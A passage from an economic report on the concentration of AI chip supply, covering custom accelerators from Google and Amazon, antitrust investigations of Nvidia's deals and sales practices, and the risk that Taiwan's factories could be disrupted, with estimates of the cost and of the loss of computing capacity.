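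In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 (City AM, *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*). Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) reports that its commitments for TPU capacity had reached about $400 billion by October. In one week that month, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says nearly 100 customers want TPUs (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace*, 2026).

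Amazon now also plans to sell its Trainium chips to data centers it doesn't run. In July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, first suggested that it might do so (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). In October he confirmed that sales would start in 2027. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to TSMC's capacity.

AI developers can't pay for all this from their own revenue, so Broadcom has teamed up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first part, completed in June, raised $35 billion for a 1-gigawatt project for Anthropic. If the rest costs as much per gigawatt, the whole program will need at least $700 billion. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* calls the financing of Broadcom's largest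 deals "murky" and notes that six customers account for most of the company's growth in AI chips. At $12 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would account for about half of the AI revenue Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027, so a funding problem at one young company could cause Broadcom to miss its forecast.

Google also supports its customers by guaranteeing data center leases. Anthropic is putting some of its TPUs in data centers that a small cloud company, Fluidstack, rents from former cryptocurrency miners. A data center lease typically runs for 15 years or more, but accelerators are only worth using for four or five, so lenders worry about who will pay the rent after that. Google has promised to pay it if Fluidstack can't. Google gets a new data center for TPUs without borrowing money or signing the lease itself, but it would owe the rent if demand for AI fell.

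Google has also invested in Anthropic, under terms that limit it to 15 percent of the company and give it no voting rights. Critics of Nvidia's investments in its customers could make the same complaint about this one, since Google's money helps a customer pay for Google's chips. Google has more income from other businesses than Nvidia does to absorb a loss, but it also competes with Anthropic in selling AI models, which Nvidia's core chip business doesn't do.

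### Do custom chips make the industry less concentrated?

Custom chips reduce concentration by the usual measure, an index that falls when TPUs and Trainium take share from Nvidia. They also give large buyers an alternative, and so more bargaining power. But there is little sign yet of lower prices. Nvidia's gross margin was slightly higher in the October quarter than a year earlier, even though Broadcom's AI sales had more than tripled. The chip shortage is one likely reason, since Nvidia doesn't have to compete on price while it can sell everything it makes. Another is that some discounts take the form of investments, which don't reduce the margin. If Nvidia's margin stays this high once chips are plentiful, that will be much stronger evidence that custom chips haven't weakened its pricing power.

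The new designers haven't reduced the industry's dependence on its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its leading-edge wafers. TSMC does nearly all of that packaging, whoever designs the chip. Tan said that customers who buy Broadcom's chips, and get their memory elsewhere, may have to delay installing them because memory is scarce.

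Custom chips may not leave more accelerators for other buyers, because packaging capacity is limited. If TSMC packages TPUs on a wafer that it would otherwise have used for Nvidia, Google needs fewer Nvidia chips, but Nvidia also has fewer to sell. A small cloud company would find about as many Nvidia chips on the market as before. It would gain only if Google's chips used scarce parts more efficiently, or if Google had helped pay for new capacity.

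Large designers may eventually bring in other suppliers. Microsoft plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its chips, and Tesla has ordered processors from Samsung. A start-up that needs 10,000 accelerators couldn't have arranged either deal, but a hyperscaler can because it orders enough chips to fill a good part of a factory.

Google, OpenAI and Meta each have their own architecture, but all three rely on Broadcom's engineers and reserved capacity to turn it into chips. MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip are alternatives, though moving a design to one of them would take years.

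The more serious objection is that designing chips gives Google control of one more stage of the AI supply chain. It already owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, rents some of it to other AI companies and trains models that compete with theirs. A start-up that wants to avoid Nvidia can rent TPUs from Google or Trainium from Amazon, but both companies also develop their own AI models. Nvidia has at least had a reason to sell to everyone, whereas Google has to choose between selling a scarce TPU and using it to improve its own products.

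Google and Amazon reduce this problem by selling chips outright, because Google can't raise the rent on TPUs that a customer owns. Oracle's decision to rent out TPUs also helps. But customers will still rely on Google for software and for the next generation of chips. And while TPUs are scarce, they will probably go to companies that can commit billions of dollars in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

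Those two companies may also change who owns the world's AI chips. Tan expects both to run their own data centers and become hyperscalers "in their own right". If they do, ownership would become somewhat less concentrated, and the five largest cloud and internet companies' share of computing capacity could fall from 71 percent. However, much of the equipment the two companies use might legally belong to investors such as Apollo and Blackstone.

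## Competition law and Nvidia

Competition law forbids cartels like the one DRAM makers ran around 2000, mergers that are likely to lessen competition, and the abuse of a dominant position, which usually means using market power to shut out rivals. A large market share is legal in itself, but the rules on abuse apply only to companies that have one. The EU's courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant. In the United States, Judge Learned Hand wrote in an influential 1945 opinion that 90 percent was enough for a monopoly and that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful. Nvidia's share of AI accelerators ranges from about half to 86 percent, depending on the measure. An American case could therefore depend on whether the court counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

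### Mellanox, Arm and Run:ai

Nvidia agreed to buy the networking company Mellanox in 2019. The two companies didn't compete, so the merger didn't raise the concentration index in any market. Regulators instead examined whether Nvidia might refuse to sell accelerators to customers who bought another company's network equipment, or make its accelerators work badly with that equipment. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions. China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), cleared it in April 2020 but banned bundling and unreasonable trading terms in China, according to Digital Watch's *China’s market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*. Nvidia also had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms for at least six years.

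In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company, from Japan's SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, including many of Nvidia's competitors, and at the time it sold no chips of its own. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021. It argued that Nvidia could withhold Arm's newest designs from competitors, charge them more, or learn their plans from the information they shared with Arm. The FTC expected the deal to harm competition in server processors, networking chips and chips for driver assistance. Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone, but regulators would have had to police that promise for years. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, before a trial, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

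Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that made software for dividing work among many GPUs. Run:ai's revenue was too small for an ordinary EU merger review, but Italy referred the deal to the European Commission. The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data center GPUs and examined whether Nvidia would make them less compatible with software that competed with Run:ai's. It approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, because customers had other software to choose from and Run:ai had only a small position in the market. Arm's licensees, by contrast, had no ready alternative, because they would have needed years to redesign their products around another company's processor architecture.

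### Groq and Hugging Face

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs accelerators for running AI models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. Groq remained a separate company and can license the same technology to others. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while other reports give $20 billion. Investors had valued the whole of Groq at $6.9 billion three months before the deal.

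American companies must notify the government of large acquisitions and wait for a review, but a non-exclusive license and hiring normally require neither. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia used a license and hiring in its deal with Groq to avoid a review, and has sent the company a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on a New York Times report. Nvidia replied that the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers, but this doesn't explain why it chose a license.

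Groq's sales were tiny compared with Nvidia's, but buyers may have lost more than its market share suggests. Groq's chips kept data in memory on the processor die and needed neither high-bandwidth memory nor TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so the company could have grown during a shortage that limited every other competitor.

To win a case, the department would have to show that the deal worked like a merger. The price is good evidence, because companies rarely pay two or three times a start-up's value just to share its technology. Under federal rules, officials must also ignore a structure that a company adopted to avoid notification. But the maximum penalty for failing to notify was $53,088 a day in 2025, so a full year would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or 0.1 percent of what it paid. Stanciuc reports that an order to unwind the deal is unlikely, and one might achieve little, because a court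 could not make the engineers return to Groq.

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face outright for $12.9 billion, so that deal does go through an ordinary review. Officials want to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Developers choose models on Hugging Face, and Nvidia could, for example, display versions that run well on AMD's chips less prominently. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

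### Investigations of how Nvidia sells its chips

Apart from merger reviews, four authorities have looked into Nvidia's conduct. The table separates what an authority or Nvidia has confirmed from what journalists have learned from unnamed sources.

| Authority | Confirmed | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| France | Investigation, close to its end in July 2026 | Plans to bring charges, in July 2024 |
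| US Justice Department | Requests for information from American regulators, which Nvidia disclosed | A broad investigation, still open in November 2026 |
| European Commission | Requests for information, which Nvidia disclosed | Questions to customers and rivals about bundling, in December 2024 |
| China | Preliminary finding of a violation, in September 2025 | A delay in publishing it until trade talks with the US |

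None of the four is known to have fined Nvidia by early December 2026.

The French case is the most advanced in Europe. Investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and the competition authority warned in 2024 that the AI industry depended on Nvidia's CUDA software. Its chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, told reporters in July 2026 that the investigation was nearly finished but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On December 4 the authority hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities on the key inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*). The European Commission's questions have not led to a publicly known formal case.

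The American investigation began under President Biden. Stan reports that it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether the company pressured buyers. The Justice Department declined to comment, but added that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That may mean the department is reluctant to sue the leading American chip company. A government stake in Nvidia, which some White House officials favor, would make a lawsuit even more awkward.

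In November the news site Semafor reported that the US Justice Department was investigating Nvidia and two other technology companies, with no sign of criminal charges, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) describes a subpoena about suspected smuggling, not competition.

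China has formally gone further than other jurisdictions but has explained its case the least. SAMR opened its investigation in December 2024 and announced nine months later that Nvidia had broken both the antimonopoly law and the Mellanox conditions. The announcement was a single sentence with no details, TrendForce (2025) reports. The violation may concern supply, because the Mellanox conditions obliged Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, while American export rules had stopped it from selling its best accelerators in China since 2022. Nvidia said it complied with the law "in all respects", according to CTech, which notes that many observers saw the investigation as retaliation for American chip restrictions. The timing also suggests a political motive. SAMR published its finding during trade talks, weeks after reaching it, according to Engadget's *China says NVIDIA's Mellanox acquisition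 violated antitrust law*.

Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025) reports that a violation can cost a company up to 10 percent of its previous year's revenue. Based on Nvidia's fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the maximum would be $1.7 billion if SAMR counted only sales in China and $13 billion if it counted worldwide sales. In November 2025 the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies, but SAMR isn't known to have closed its investigation of Nvidia.

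### What would prove the suspected practices

Nvidia's general answer is that it "competes on merit" and that customers can choose whichever product suits them. Different practices would require different evidence to contradict this.

Selling accelerators and network equipment in one rack is not illegal if customers can also buy them separately on reasonable terms. A bundle becomes a problem when its discount is so large that an equally efficient seller of one part can't match it. Suppose Nvidia charges $90 million for a group of accelerators and $10 million for the network when a customer buys both, but $94 million for the same accelerators if the customer buys another company's network. A competitor would then have to charge less than $6 million for its network to beat the bundle. If the network costs Nvidia $7 million to make, an equally efficient competitor would lose money at that price.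 A federal appeals court adopted roughly this test in 2008, in a case about hospitals. Applying it to Nvidia would require contracts and cost data that aren't public, though investigators can demand them.

Favoritism is harder to detect during a shortage because some customers have to wait anyway. In early 2024 Ross, who then ran Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor. Nvidia denied the accusation, and Ross now works there. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia allocates chips fairly and tries not to send them to data centers that aren't ready. An investigator could test this by comparing customers that ordered similar quantities at the same time and had power and buildings ready. If those that also bought from AMD consistently waited longer, that would suggest favoritism. Internal messages linking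 a delay to a customer's other purchases would be stronger evidence.

A discount for buying mostly from one supplier can have much the same effect as an exclusivity clause in a contract, but it is harder to identify. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, mainly for giving computer makers such rebates between 2002 and 2007. The EU's courts annulled that fine because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The Commission then fined Intel €376 million for paying computer makers to delay or cancel products with AMD chips, and a court cut that to €237 million in December 2025. Authorities investigating Nvidia would also need evidence of effects on competition, and a case that took as long as Intel's would last through many generations of accelerators.

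Nvidia's financing of its customers could also work like an exclusive contract if it required them to buy only Nvidia chips. Financing a customer's purchase of Nvidia chips is not enough to prove exclusivity, because the customer may still be free to buy AMD chips with its own money. Nvidia paused financing deals with AI cloud companies in August 2026 amid antitrust concerns, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026).

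### Can antitrust reach suppliers abroad?

Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated steps of AI production because they are under foreign or state control, so only export controls and industrial policy can change them. This argument doesn't apply to Nvidia, which is American and has most of the accelerator market. It also understates antitrust's reach over many foreign companies.

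American antitrust law covers conduct abroad that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce. The Justice Department used it against the DRAM cartel, and all four makers that paid criminal fines were foreign. A foreign supplier with customers, offices or factories in the United States can't easily ignore an American court. TSMC, for example, has factories in Arizona, and ASML develops its EUV light sources in San Diego.

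Merger control reaches across borders too. China set conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company, and an American lawsuit helped stop Arm's Japanese owner, SoftBank, from selling it to Nvidia. The chip equipment makers Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron dropped their merger in 2015 after the US Justice Department rejected their proposed remedy. Without that decision, four companies would probably dominate chip equipment today instead of five.

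American competition law has limited reach abroad. In a case about price-fixed phone screens, a federal appeals court rejected most of Motorola's claim for damages because its foreign subsidiaries had bought the screens abroad. American cloud companies could have a similar problem if a Taiwanese server maker bought overpriced chips for them, although the government could still prosecute. In 2021, another appeals court threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to fix prices. Akimitsu's argument is strong here, because a court is unlikely to do much about gallium, a metal used in some chips, when China produces 99 percent of it and the Chinese government decides who may buy it.

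ASML and TSMC are hard to sue more because no offense has been proven than because of where they are based. Both gained most of their market share by investing when competitors gave up, and American law allows a company that lawfully became a monopoly to charge high prices. European law forbids excessive prices, but these cases are rare and hard to win, and TSMC and ASML charge less than their customers could pay. An American ASML with the same history would be just as hard to sue. Akimitsu is right that a merger review can't "compel a second firm into existence", but that is true in any country.

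### Remedies when there is only one supplier

A fine would do little to open the accelerator market. The French authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $21.6 billion for Nvidia, based on the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia earned more than three times that amount in operating income in the October quarter.

Orders against particular practices would be more useful. An authority could bar Nvidia from making the price or delivery date of accelerators depend on what else a customer buys. It could also strike out the CUDA license clause that forbids reverse engineering the software's output to make it run on other companies' chips. Forcing Nvidia to sell its networking business would be more drastic but feasible, since Mellanox was a separate company until Nvidia bought it in 2020. None of these orders would increase the supply of packaging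 or memory, so rivals might not gain many sales until the shortage eased.

A legal order requiring Nvidia to treat all customers equally is difficult to write during a shortage. If Nvidia had to fill the same fraction of every request, customers would request more chips than they needed. If it had to serve customers on a first come, first served basis, according to when they signed, the companies able to commit years ahead would still come first. An auction would favor the companies with the most cash.

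Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that competition enforcement is necessary but not sufficient, and recommends adding interoperability rules and public computing capacity for researchers. Public capacity would help universities that can't outbid hyperscalers. But governments would have to buy the same scarce chips, so public capacity would affect the distribution of chips more than the total supply.

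Even breaking up ASML wouldn't give buyers two independent sources, because both halves would need mirrors from Zeiss. They would also have to duplicate research that one company now does once. Forcing ASML to license its patents might help a newcomer eventually. AT&T agreed in 1956 to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and three colleagues found in 2020 that this led to more inventions by other companies, but mainly outside telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market. A license to ASML's patents also wouldn't include its engineers' experience or a supply of mirrors and lasers.

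Competition authorities can do more to protect a future entrant. If another company developed an EUV machine and couldn't buy mirrors because of an agreement between Zeiss and ASML, an authority could challenge that agreement. Authorities can also stop a dominant company from buying a small, promising rival, provided merger law covers deals like Nvidia's with Groq.

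## If Taiwan's factories stopped

TSMC makes its AI chips mainly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI, and competition law can't change where its factories are. Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, imports almost all of its energy, and lies about 160 kilometers from China, which claims the island as its own.

### How much production is in Taiwan

TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity, but not all of it is in Taiwan. TSMC has said its first two Arizona factories will process more than 600,000 wafers a year once both are finished, so the one already running can probably process about 300,000. That is 8 percent of the 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, which leaves Taiwan with a little over 80 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity.

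TrendForce similarly estimates that Taiwan has 80 percent of the world's capacity for processes that use EUV machines, according to Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. Taiwan's share is 68 percent if slightly older processes are included (16 nanometers and below). TrendForce expects this broader share to fall to 60 percent in 2027, while the American share rises from 12 to 17 percent.

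An earlier forecast of this kind was too optimistic about diversification. According to Taipei Times (2023), TrendForce expected in May 2023 that Taiwan's share of 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer chips would drop from 80 percent to 66 percent by 2026. Taiwan's share still seems to be about 80 percent, at least for chips at 5 nanometers and below.

Advanced packaging is even more concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC does close to 90 percent of it for AI accelerators, by Akimitsu's count, and nearly all of that work is done on the island. The company has raised its target for CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. The high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea also has to go to Taiwan to be built into an accelerator.

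### Past interruptions and how long they lasted

On April 3, 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within 10 hours and all of them within three days. The company lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $93 million) after insurance, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. The power stayed on and the EUV machines were not damaged, according to Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Estimates TWD 127.7 Billion Damage from Taiwan Earthquake*. The figure in that headline is in Korean won, mislabeled as Taiwan dollars.

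A weaker earthquake on January 21, 2025 cost more, about NT$5.3 billion ($161 million), according to Taipei Times (2025). It was centered in Chiayi, near the Tainan factories where TSMC makes 3- and 5-nanometer chips. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* cites a press estimate of up to 20,000 damaged wafers, which would be about 0.6 percent of the more than three million TSMC ships each quarter. TSMC (2025) found no structural damage, and production was back to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). The company kept its full-year forecast.

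Both recoveries were quick because the buildings, the machines and the power supply survived. In September 1999 an earthquake in central Taiwan cut power to the chip factories in Hsinchu for several days, although the factories were mostly sound. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan did much more damage to a Renesas plant in Naka. Renesas made about 40 percent of the world's microcontrollers for cars. The plant took almost three months to restart, and it would have taken longer if Renesas's customers, including carmakers, hadn't sent as many as 2,500 workers a day to help with repairs.

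Nexperia's factories were undamaged in 2025, but its customers still ran out of parts. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors. It sells more than 110 billion of them a year for about $2 billion, or less than two cents each. The Dutch government took control of major company decisions on September 30, fearing that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Four days later, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages around 70 percent of the chips the company makes in Europe.

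By the end of October, Honda had stopped a car factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It estimated the cost at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion. China started to grant exemptions in November, after talks with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. But Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were still in dispute, and Honda halted factories in Japan and China again around the new year. The length of the interruption depended on two governments and a divided company, so repairs could not have shortened it.

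In March 2026, war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping and cut off Qatar's exports. Qatar had supplied around 30 percent of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas and about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories use helium for cooling and for finding leaks. TSMC's revenue still reached $40.2 billion in the second quarter. Taiwan could buy gas from other countries, and ships could still reach its ports. A blockade of Taiwan would also stop those replacement cargoes.

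*How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) argues that even days without Taiwan's advanced chips would affect supplies and prices around the world. But the earthquakes suggest that a few lost days matter very little, since TSMC can make up most of the lost output within the quarter. Weeks without power would be much more serious, and damage to clean rooms could take months to repair.

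### How the loss of one supplier spreads

Two studies have measured how much a disaster at one company hurts others. Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat's *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016) examined 41 large natural disasters in the United States from 1978 to 2013. American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, which let the economists link suppliers to customers. They then compared the sales of customers that had a supplier in the disaster area with those of customers that did not.

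One study found that a disaster at a supplier reduced its customers' sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though they usually bought only a small share of their inputs from it. Customers lost about $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales the supplier lost. Nearly all of the effect came from suppliers of specialized goods, which the study identified by the suppliers' research spending, their patents and whether their products trade on an exchange. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, because a company that can't finish its product stops buying the remaining parts. If TSMC stopped, SK Hynix would lose sales of its high-bandwidth memory for the same reason.

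The $2.40 average is far too low for TSMC. Multiplying TSMC's revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by 2.4 gives $112 billion in lost sales for its customers. Nvidia alone sold $115.8 billion of products in its latest quarter, and nearly all of them need TSMC's chips.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Carvalho and three colleagues traced the damage from Japan's 2011 earthquake through several links of the supply chain, using a credit-reporting agency's records of which Japanese companies bought from which others. In the year after the earthquake, companies outside the disaster area that had a supplier inside it grew 3 to 4 percentage points less than similar companies without one. Companies that had lost a customer there grew about 3 points less. Suppliers' suppliers and customers' customers also lost sales, but not as much.

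They then put these links into a model of the whole economy and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. The four worst-hit prefectures produced a little under 5 percent of Japan's output. The national loss was fairly small because most companies found other suppliers or resumed production within the year. Chip designers that depend on TSMC could not do that, because moving a design to Samsung or Intel takes a year or more, and neither has enough spare capacity.

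### Estimates of the cost of a blockade or war

Estimates of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips range from $500 billion to $10 trillion, mostly because they count different things. The lowest comes from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the highest from Bloomberg Economics in 2024. Rhodium Group, a research firm, and the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, published estimates in between.

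| Estimate | What happens | Cost | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion | Electronics makers' lost revenue |
| Rhodium, 2022 | Blockade | over $2 trillion | Activity at risk, before sanctions or a military response |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, 2023 | Blockade | $2.7 trillion | World output in the first year |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Blockade | about 5% of world output | Chips, trade and financial markets |
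| Bloomberg, 2024 | War | $10 trillion, about 10% of world output | The same, with much greater disruption |

BCG's figure is out of date. Nvidia alone expects revenue of around $420 billion this fiscal year, not much less than BCG's estimate for all electronics makers combined. Revenue also isn't directly comparable with output, because adding up the losses of suppliers and their customers counts the same chips more than once.

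Bloomberg's estimates are so high because they include much more than chips. In its war scenario, China's trade with the United States and its allies largely breaks down, and stock markets fall. These effects would be severe even if Taiwan made no chips. Rhodium left out sanctions and military responses because it considered them too uncertain to estimate, so its figure is better read as a minimum. All of the estimates depend on how long the crisis lasts, which no one can know in advance.

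A blockade could stop the factories without anyone firing at them. Taiwan generates almost half of its electricity from natural gas, and the law requires only enough storage for 11 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published 26 war games in 2025 in which gas was the first fuel to run out, after about ten days. Taiwan could burn more coal and ration electricity, but the government would have to choose between supplying factories and homes. TSMC also needs chemicals and spare parts from Japan, Europe and the United States. A looser blockade, with Chinese inspections but no ban on shipping, might leave the factories running but lead insurers and customers to look for ways to withdraw.

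### What a stop would take from AI

AI chips already in data centers would keep working, so the world's computing capacity would grow more slowly before it began to shrink. The faster capacity had been growing, the more growth the world would lose.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold by the middle of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total then grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in mid-2026, the world had about 33 million by then (12.6 × 2.6). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is 26 percent a quarter.

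Sales were probably about 8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. They may have been nearer 9 million, since Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million. If they were 8 million, fourth-quarter sales would be 10 million, and the world would end 2026 with 51 million. The table shows what would happen if deliveries stopped on January 1, 2027. It assumes that after a three-month stop, deliveries resume at the level planned for January and grow at the usual rate.

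| | End of March 2027 | End of December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 64 million | 125 million |
| Three-month stop | 51 million | 100 million |
| Shortfall | 20% | 20% |
| Twelve-month stop | 51 million | 51 million |
| Shortfall | 20% | 59% |

The starting total hardly affects the percentages. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the shortfall after a stop of t years is:

shortfall = 1 − 1/2.5ᵗ

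This gives a shortfall of 20 percent for a three-month stop and 60 percent for a full year. A three-month stop would leave the world permanently three months behind unless the factories could catch up. If production resumed at the rate it would have reached without the stop, for example because TSMC had kept installing machines, the shortfall at the end of 2027 would be only 10 percent.

If Taiwan's factories stopped, chips that had already left Taiwan would keep arriving in data centers for some weeks. But a wafer spends about three months in the factory before packaging begins. So if TSMC had to scrap the wafers in process, a three-month closure would interrupt deliveries for about six months, and the shortfall would be 37 percent.

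The calculation also assumes that no accelerators come from anywhere else. Huawei, which uses a separate supply chain in China, shipped about 3 percent of new capacity at the end of 2025. If it kept supplying that share of the capacity the world would otherwise have bought, the shortfall after twelve months would be 57 percent instead of 59.

Some existing chips would wear out, and operators would have no replacements. Epoch AI ignores retirements because growth makes them unimportant, but they would matter during a long stop. Most of the world's AI chips are new, though. By Epoch AI's figures, chips sold before 2024 provide about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the 51 million. Cloud companies would probably keep even those running, since nothing better would be available.

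Existing chips would become much more expensive to rent. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for AI models' output was already growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The fastest-growing companies would fall furthest short of their plans. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. After a twelve-month stop, a company that had expected to quadruple its capacity in that year would have only a quarter of what it had planned, unless it outbid others for chips they were already using. Google and Amazon own the chips they rent out, so they could keep more for themselves.

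### Factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany

The main American response is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion in grants for chip manufacturing and created a tax credit for 25 percent of the cost of new factories. The government awarded TSMC $6.6 billion of the grants. TSMC had already announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, so the law can't fully explain its investment there. But the company has since raised its planned investment in the state from $12 billion to $165 billion. Congress increased the tax credit to 35 percent in 2025, which could be worth $7 billion on a $20 billion factory, more than TSMC's grant.

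TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production on the 4-nanometer process at the end of 2024. A second should start making 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027. According to Haver Analytics, TSMC expects about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below to be in Arizona once all the factories it planned in 2025 are finished, and it has since committed to five more.

The first Arizona factory could already make millions of AI chips a year. The 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units in Epoch AI's cost model need around 250,000 wafers, and the factory's estimated yearly capacity is 300,000. Blackwell uses a version of the 4-nanometer process, and Nvidia announced the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025. But Apple and AMD also need some of the capacity, and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin uses the 3-nanometer process.

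Blackwell dies made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near TSMC's Arizona factory and plans to start production in early 2028. TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona isn't due before then. If Taiwan's factories stopped before either plant opened, few other plants could turn Arizona's dies into accelerators. A packaging plant in Arizona would do more for the supply of AI chips than another wafer factory.

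Arizona also depends on Taiwan for expertise. Haver Analytics points out that TSMC keeps its leading-edge research and trial production on the island, and argues that the company's foreign factories therefore strengthen Taiwan's position. That seems right for future processes. A factory with an established process could probably keep running for some time without help from Taiwan, though none has had to.

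The extra cost of making chips in the United States is small compared with an accelerator's price. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5 to 20 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. For a B200, even 20 percent would add about $180 to the cost of the processor dies, which is less than 1 percent of the chip's selling price. The difference would matter more to a maker of cheap phones. TSMC expects its factories abroad to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in their early years, and by 3 to 4 points later.

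TSMC's factories in Japan and Germany do little for AI so far. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, has made 12- to 28-nanometer chips since late 2024, mainly for cars, cameras and industrial equipment. TSMC plans to make similar chips in Dresden from 2027. These factories would help with a shortage like the one carmakers had in 2021. TSMC also plans to make 3-nanometer chips at a second factory in Kumamoto, but that is some years away.

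### Tariffs and the 2026 trade terms

The US government has also used tariffs to get companies to move. Under terms announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, a company building a chip factory in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the special tariffs on semiconductors. Once the factory is finished, the limit drops to 1.5 times its capacity, so a company whose factory processes 300,000 wafers a year could import chips from another 450,000 without paying those tariffs.

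This rewards construction without cutting off supplies in the meantime. A high tariff on all Taiwanese chips would mostly have raised American companies' costs, since they have nowhere else to buy them. The United States did impose a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips in January, but it exempted those for American data centers, so hyperscalers have little reason to change suppliers.

The terms are also vague about how much should move. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. BCG's 2021 study estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. It would cost far more now, because TSMC plans to spend more than $60 billion this year just to expand and update its factories.

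### Stockpiles

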